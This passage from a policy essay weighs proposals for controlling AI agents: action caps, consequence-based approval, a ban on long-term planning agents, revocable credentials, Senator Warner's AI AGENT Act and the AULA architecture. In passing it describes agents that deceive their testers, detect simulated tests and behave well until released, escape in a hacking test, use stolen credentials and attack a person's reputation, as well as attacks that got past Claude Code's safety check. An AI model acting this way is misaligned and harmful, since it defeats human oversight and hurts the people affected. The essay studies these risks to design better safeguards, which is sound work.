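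| By consequence | Before an irreversible or public action | Checks increase only if such actions do | Split the harm into harmless-looking steps | One before release, plus any for destructive commands |

A cap on actions is useful for fast agents, and a time limit for slow ones that run for months. An agent that acts twice a day would take 50 days to reach a cap of 100 actions. A law could set both limits and require a review at whichever one the agent reaches first.

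Several proposals favour a cap based on the consequences of an agent's actions. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) suggests that the UK government may want to require explicit human approval for certain types of action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an agent can work with high autonomy, even under strict rules, if it only monitors and cannot alter official records.

The automated check in Claude Code is a working example. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the human testers did. It is less reliable against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an outside safety company, found ways past it, and the check still missed 7% of Apollo's attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, without the agent making progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Because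 this limit counts blocked actions instead of all actions, it rarely interrupts the user when nothing goes wrong.

A cap based on consequences works only if someone can recognise a dangerous action beforehand, and Osogami is worried about sequences in which no single action looks dangerous. Limits on running totals solve part of the problem. For example, a daily spending limit would work for the agent that kept reordering paper. But nobody knows what to add up when the route to a global catastrophe is unknown, and the number of actions is a crude substitute.

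For most agents, regulators would get more protection by requiring approval of consequential actions, with a count or time limit as a backup. The case for Osogami's cap is strongest where nobody can list the possible harms in advance, but clean test runs are also the weakest evidence of safety from those harms.

### A ban on long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argues that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents (LTPAs), and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. LTPAs are algorithms designed to make plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a goal better over a long period.

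They are most concerned about agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. An agent trying to get as much reward as possible has an incentive to deceive people who can withhold it, or to take away their control. A more capable agent would be better at both.

Safety tests of such an agent would then be either dangerous or uninformative. If a test gives the agent a real chance to escape human control, the agent may escape. If the test only simulates that chance, an agent that recognises the simulation has a reason to behave well until it is released. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy in September 2024, Michael Cohen warned that simulated tests could work for years and then fail with the first agent that recognised them as simulations.

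One objection is that tests still find problems. *LPS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models on long computer tasks with simulated tools. Ambiguous requests caused trouble even when no one tried to mislead the agent, and models that resisted a direct malicious instruction did not necessarily resist misleading feedback from their surroundings. OpenAI's hacking test in July was dangerous because the agents escaped, but it also taught people that such an escape was possible.

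These examples only partly answer Cohen and colleagues. A failed test is informative, but a regulator who approves agents has to rely on passed tests, and an agent might pass by recognising the test and changing its behaviour. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes requiring developers to test agents before deployment at standard levels of agency, much as carmakers carry out crash tests, although a car can't recognise that it is being tested.

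*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that regulation should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their safety evaluations. A developer would have to explain why it expects an agent to behave the same way outside testing. Osogami's safety evidence depends on the same assumption, and he acknowledges that an agent might behave harmlessly until a date it has chosen.

Another objection is that if the danger is a matter of degree, any legal line will put similar systems on opposite sides. Current chatbots learn first by imitating human text and then from rewards, and Cohen calls them an "unholy hybrid". A participant in a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says the danger rises along a spectrum as training depends more on outcomes and measures them over longer periods.

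Cohen suggests using training compute as a rough proxy for capability but does not settle on a figure. Osogami agrees with much of the case against these agents but objects to this measure because it misses the capability that agents gain at run time. Cohen accepts that a ban would also stop some harmless agents. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people and relax the ban once researchers know how to make long-term planners safe.

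The premise about reward is also disputable. Rewarding an agent for finishing tasks might teach it useful habits without making it seek the reward itself. Cohen says his conclusion applies only to agents that meet certain assumptions, and that many academics dismiss it as speculation without identifying a fault in the argument. But a law banning a whole class of systems needs some evidence that real systems meet those assumptions.

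Replies published since 2025 have mostly offered alternatives instead of criticizing either proposal directly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict without pursuing goals in the world. Companies that used it in place of agents would lose much of what they want from agents, because a person or another program would still have to do the work.

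Osogami's cap limits how long an agent acts without review, but not how far ahead it plans. An agent could use its 100 actions to begin a year-long plan, save its notes and continue after a careless approval. A ban on building such agents would prevent this if it worked, and would also avoid the risk of someone removing the action counter. The cap's advantage is that people could keep using agents for short tasks while regulators collected evidence about longer ones.

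## Proposals for registered, expiring and revocable authority

Osogami's cap needs a reliable counter wherever an agent runs. Other proposals limit the agent's authority instead, so that the shops, banks and websites it deals with can turn it away. Under these proposals, the agent may do only certain things, its authority lapses unless someone renews it, and its user can withdraw it at any time.

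In a 2024 *Atlantic* article, "We Need to Control AI Agents Now", Jonathan Zittrain, faculty director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, called for agents that wind down after a set number of actions, a set time or a set amount of impact. He also discussed the article in *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024). He compares agents to dials that become more agentic as someone turns them up from 0 towards 11 (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2024). A wind-down limit would return the dial to 0 unless someone intervened.

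Software can count actions and minutes, but it can measure impact only if the impact has a unit, such as money for purchases. Damage to a reputation, as in the attack on Scott Shambaugh, has no such unit.

### How an expiring credential works

A *credential* is a digital record of who granted an agent its authority and what the agent may do. The issuer signs it with a secret key so other people's software can detect a forgery.

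Suppose the woman who works from home gives her shopping agent a credential to buy office supplies, at up to $100 an order, until 6 p.m. on Friday. The agent presents it with each order. The shop's software verifies the signature, checks that the order is within the limits and that the credential has not expired, then accepts or refuses the order and logs the result. After 6 p.m. on Friday the agent may still be running, but no shop that checks credentials will sell to it.

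Expiry is a fallback because the agent loses its authority even if its user has forgotten about it. This protection disappears if a program automatically renews the credential without asking the user. A user who clicks "renew" without checking the agent gets little more protection, just as careless approvals defeat a cap on consecutive actions.

A limit on each order would not stop the agent that kept reordering paper, because every box cost less than $100. Stopping it would still require a daily spending limit on the card.

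### The delay between a decision and its effect

Withdrawing authority early is harder than letting it expire, because a shop that checks only the expiry time won't know that the user has revoked it. If an agent takes 10 actions a minute and its credential stays valid for 60 minutes after the user revokes it, the agent can take up to 600 more actions.

In the loss formula, those 60 minutes count as time to halt. They would raise the loss in the first worked example from $2,100 to $5,000.

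Credentials that expire sooner reduce the delay, but agents have to contact the issuing service more often to renew them. The figures in the table are for a hypothetical million agents, each taking 10 actions a minute and renewing its credential just as it expires, with expiry times spread evenly.

| Credential lifetime | Most actions after revocation | Requests to the service | Effect of a 30-minute outage |
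|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 600 | About 280 a second | Half the agents lose their authority |
| 5 minutes | 50 | About 3,300 a second | All lose it within 5 minutes |
| Check at every action | Almost none | About 167,000 a second | All stop at once |

Checking an agent's authority at every action removes most of the delay in revocation, but it makes the checking service a point of failure for all agents. If shops accept agents whenever the service doesn't respond, an attacker could keep a revoked agent working by taking the service offline.

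A sensible scheme would probably require stricter checks for more consequential actions. An agent could read product pages for an hour on one credential but would need a fresh check before making a payment or deleting something. An outage in the checking service would then block the consequential actions while the others continued.

### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill on 29 June 2026 that would apply part of this idea to consumer agents. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), people could appoint an agent to shop, manage their posts or change their settings on any online platform with more than 50 million US customers. They would have to authorise the agent in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner".

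The agent's provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC could let providers register by vouching for themselves, and it or an approved certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. Under this wording, an agent might work for almost six months before anyone checked its provider's claims. People who run an agent for their own use also count as providers, so a hobbyist would have to register before using a platform's interface for agents.

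The draft would give users an easy way to revoke an agent's authority and a mechanism for promptly notifying the platform. It would also give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, 180 days to find or write technical standards for limited and revocable credentials, proof of an agent's identity and registration, and real-time revocation. Until the FTC or NIST set a time limit, a platform could argue that a 60-minute delay was prompt. The draft says that a platform "may" block an agent after the user withdraws consent, but "must" would have been safer.

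The draft's definition of an agent does not require the agent's authority to expire. If a user sets up an agent in January and forgets about it, the agent can still act for her in December. Unlike revocation, Zittrain's limits would also help users who don't notice a problem.

Platforms could limit the frequency and volume of an agent's requests or charge for heavy use. These limits must be proportionate to the platform's own costs and risks, so they need not depend on how fast a user can review the agent's actions.

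The agent must keep real-time records and show them to its user on request, except for records the user has told it to delete. The exception protects privacy, but an operator like the one in the matplotlib case could use it to erase the evidence a victim needs.

Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. According to the U.S. Senate record, the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes it as pending there. The firm notes that the bill doesn't settle when an agent's act legally binds its user, or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent exceeds its authority.

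### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

Blycha, Myint and colleagues set out a much more detailed scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026). They have a commercial interest in it, because they invite confidential business discussions with governments that want to build such systems and organisations that want to use registered agents. They cite a patent application by the company LexChip for one component, a chip that enforces legal rules inside a device.

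Suppose a furniture maker wants an agent to buy timber. It registers the agent with an independent registry, which links it to an identified person or company and rejects agents whose ownership is unclear. The furniture maker then signs a *smart legal instrument*, a contract or policy that combines ordinary legal text with rules that software can run. The instrument might let the agent buy from ten approved suppliers at up to $5,000 an order and require a manager's approval for larger orders.

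Separate software, which Blycha and colleagues call a legal interlock, compares each proposed act with the instrument before the agent carries it out. It allows the act, denies it, forwards it to a system with more information, or escalates it to the responsible person. If the agent proposes an $8,000 order, the manager receives a fixed description of that order. Once she approves, the interlock executes that exact order, so the agent can't substitute a different one.

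An agent may create a helper only if the instrument permits it, and the helper can never have more authority than the agent. The furniture maker's agent couldn't, for example, create a helper that may place $50,000 orders. But ten helpers could each place a $5,000 order unless the instrument also caps the group's total.

If the manager doesn't answer, the $8,000 order waits, because the interlock won't release it without her approval. The agent can continue with smaller orders until its credential expires. If the interlock loses contact with the system that holds the agent's legal status, it uses its last saved copy of the rules for a limited period. The company sets both periods when it drafts the instrument, so a careless company could set them to a month.

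A manager may also approve requests too readily. AULA can respond to a large number of escalations by narrowing the agent's authority or requiring a second approver, and it records every approval against a named person. Blycha and colleagues accept that their design does not cover the quality of the manager's judgement. If she approves as readily as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, naming her may serve only to identify someone to blame.

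### Revocation under AULA

When the furniture maker revokes the agent's authority, the system immediately notifies the interlock, cancels every helper's credentials and informs suppliers. Revocation doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, because suppliers' systems reject its orders even if it keeps running. It is also more selective than shutting down a whole model, because the model can keep working for other customers.

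A supplier that hasn't heard that the authority was withdrawn may keep accepting orders until the credential expires, so the credential's lifetime sets the maximum delay, as in the example of 600 actions. AULA logs when the company withdrew the authority and when the agent stopped. A regulator could use the two times to measure the actual delay and set a limit on it.

The contract between the companies can add a longer delay by requiring notice, or time to remedy a fault, before revocation takes effect. During a 24-hour notice period, an agent that takes 10 actions a minute could take 14,400 more. Blycha and colleagues provide for narrowing an agent's authority instead of ending it, and a well-drafted contract would let the company narrow it immediately.

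Under the common law of agency, a company that has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound to a supplier who deals with the agent in good faith, without knowing that its authority has ended. Companies that use AULA could agree that an electronic revocation counts as notice, but legislators would have to decide whether it also counts as notice to people who never signed such a contract.

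Nobody has yet shown that AULA reduces harm. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that it still needs empirical validation. They say that simulations comparing agents using AULA with agents under existing controls are under way, and that they will report the results in a separate paper. Favourable results would be useful evidence, but simulations could not show how a tired manager or a determined thief would behave. Blycha and colleagues also describe their statements that AULA prevents certain failures as "design claims", which still need a formal specification and an analysis of possible attacks.

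Some technical parts of these proposals already exist. NVIDIA launched a platform in September 2026 that isolates each agent, and Blycha and colleagues cite the company's claim that its hardware design can quarantine an escaping agent within milliseconds. That is far faster than waiting for a credential to expire. But the platform enforces only the rules of the company that runs the agent, and a timber supplier can't use it to find out who authorised an order or who will pay.

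### Standards that are hard to turn into code

A computer can check an order against a $5,000 limit, but many legal duties use words like "reasonable". Warner's draft requires an agent to act as an ordinarily prudent person would and to respect its user's "reasonable expectations". Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected. A $300 limit in the credential would block a $900 room but allow a $290 room next to a building site.

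Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, considers it a very hard technical problem to keep agents faithful to their users and to verify that they remain so. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), she doubts that even willing providers can entirely control what their agents do. To address this, the draft would let independent bodies certify agents and assess them periodically. The FTC would then presume that a certified agent meets its duties unless someone proves otherwise. A certifier can examine how an agent generally behaves, but it won't see individual actions such as a hotel booking.

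Blycha and colleagues would let an AI evaluator judge whether an act meets a standard written in ordinary language. If the act satisfies the coded rules but seems to breach the standard, the interlock can send it to a person. Blycha and colleagues cite research showing that language models rate their own outputs more favourably than those of other models, and that AI agents can collude in secret. The instrument can therefore require the learning component that supports the interlock to run on a different model from the agent's. That component may restrict the agent but never give it more authority. An error by the component can't override the written rules, but it can let through a bad act that the rules don't forbid.

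AULA therefore depends heavily on whoever drafts those rules. Blycha and colleagues warn that poor drafting can do more harm than it prevents, and few lawyers have written contracts that software must interpret thousands of times a day.

### Agents that never register

An operator who wants to cause harm has no reason to register. Hadfield (2024) warned in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* that such agents could wreak economic havoc. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) argues that enforcers need ways to identify people who use agents to cause harm. Registration would have given Shambaugh someone to sue only if the attacking agent's operator had registered or the website that published its post had required registration.

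Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Warner's bill gives agents a separate way to access each platform but doesn't address an agent that controls the user's own browser and appears to be the user. According to CyberScoop, the FTC could remove violators from its list but couldn't bar platforms from using providers that don't meet the standards.

Blycha and colleagues reply that companies can enforce registration by refusing to deal with unregistered agents. A single bank could adopt such a rule without waiting for a law. They report that banks have already begun to block outside agents from customer accounts, because banks have no agreed way to check what the customer authorised or who is liable. A recognised credential would give those banks a reason to admit some agents.

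Proponents of registration concede that a participant with the means and motive can still operate outside the scheme, and that its benefits grow with the share of agents that register. If few shops check credentials, a registered agent would bear the cost of the scheme while competing with agents that ignore it.

Refusing to deal with an agent also doesn't stop it from breaking in. Hugging Face never agreed to deal with OpenAI's agents, and California's complaint alleges that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems using stolen credentials. A thief with a valid credential looks like its owner to the service that checks it. Short lifetimes help here as well, since a credential that lasts five minutes can be used for at most five minutes after it is stolen.

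### Privacy and control of the registry

A service that checks everything users' agents do would have logs that could reveal the users' purchases, medical appointments and political donations. A government or a thief might want those logs. Warner's draft would bar agents from using their users' data for advertising or profiling. CyberScoop reports that the draft would also link each agent to its human operator's identity, which would make it easier for victims to bring claims but harder for people to use agents anonymously.

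AULA keeps names, contract terms and prices out of its public register. Anyone can check that an agent is registered and not revoked. The registrar holds the owner's identity and discloses it only as the law provides. The private system that manages an agent's authority keeps a full legal record. Blycha and colleagues say that its operator should owe duties of confidentiality to a court or regulator, but they consider the regulation of these operators unsettled.

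Whoever issues credentials can also decide who does business. A large platform could reject rival agents on security grounds, or a dominant registry could charge high fees. Under Warner's draft, a platform would have to explain each security refusal to the FTC, and the rejected provider could appeal. The draft would also bar certifiers from belonging to a single platform or agent provider, or getting most of their revenue from one.

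Blycha and colleagues argue that companies that build agents shouldn't own or run the infrastructure that governs them. They propose open protocols, so that a country could replace its registry software without losing its records. Someone would still have to maintain the protocols, and the cost of registration and legal drafting may burden small firms more than large ones.

### Acts that are already complete

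Revocation stops future acts but doesn't undo past ones, such as sending an email, deleting a database or publishing a post that thousands of people have read. For the most serious acts, AULA can therefore require prior approval from several separately run interlocks. Its contracts can also specify who pays for losses incurred before a revocation takes effect. A stranger who suffers harm isn't party to those contracts and would have to rely on negligence law.

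A waiting period could make some acts reversible. If a shop holds each order from an agent for an hour and checks the agent's credential again before shipping, a user can stop the delivery by revoking the agent's authority within that hour. A website could hold posts about named people in the same way. However, holding orders also delays every legitimate one by an hour, and a waiting period doesn't suit work that has to happen at once, such as an emergency server repair.
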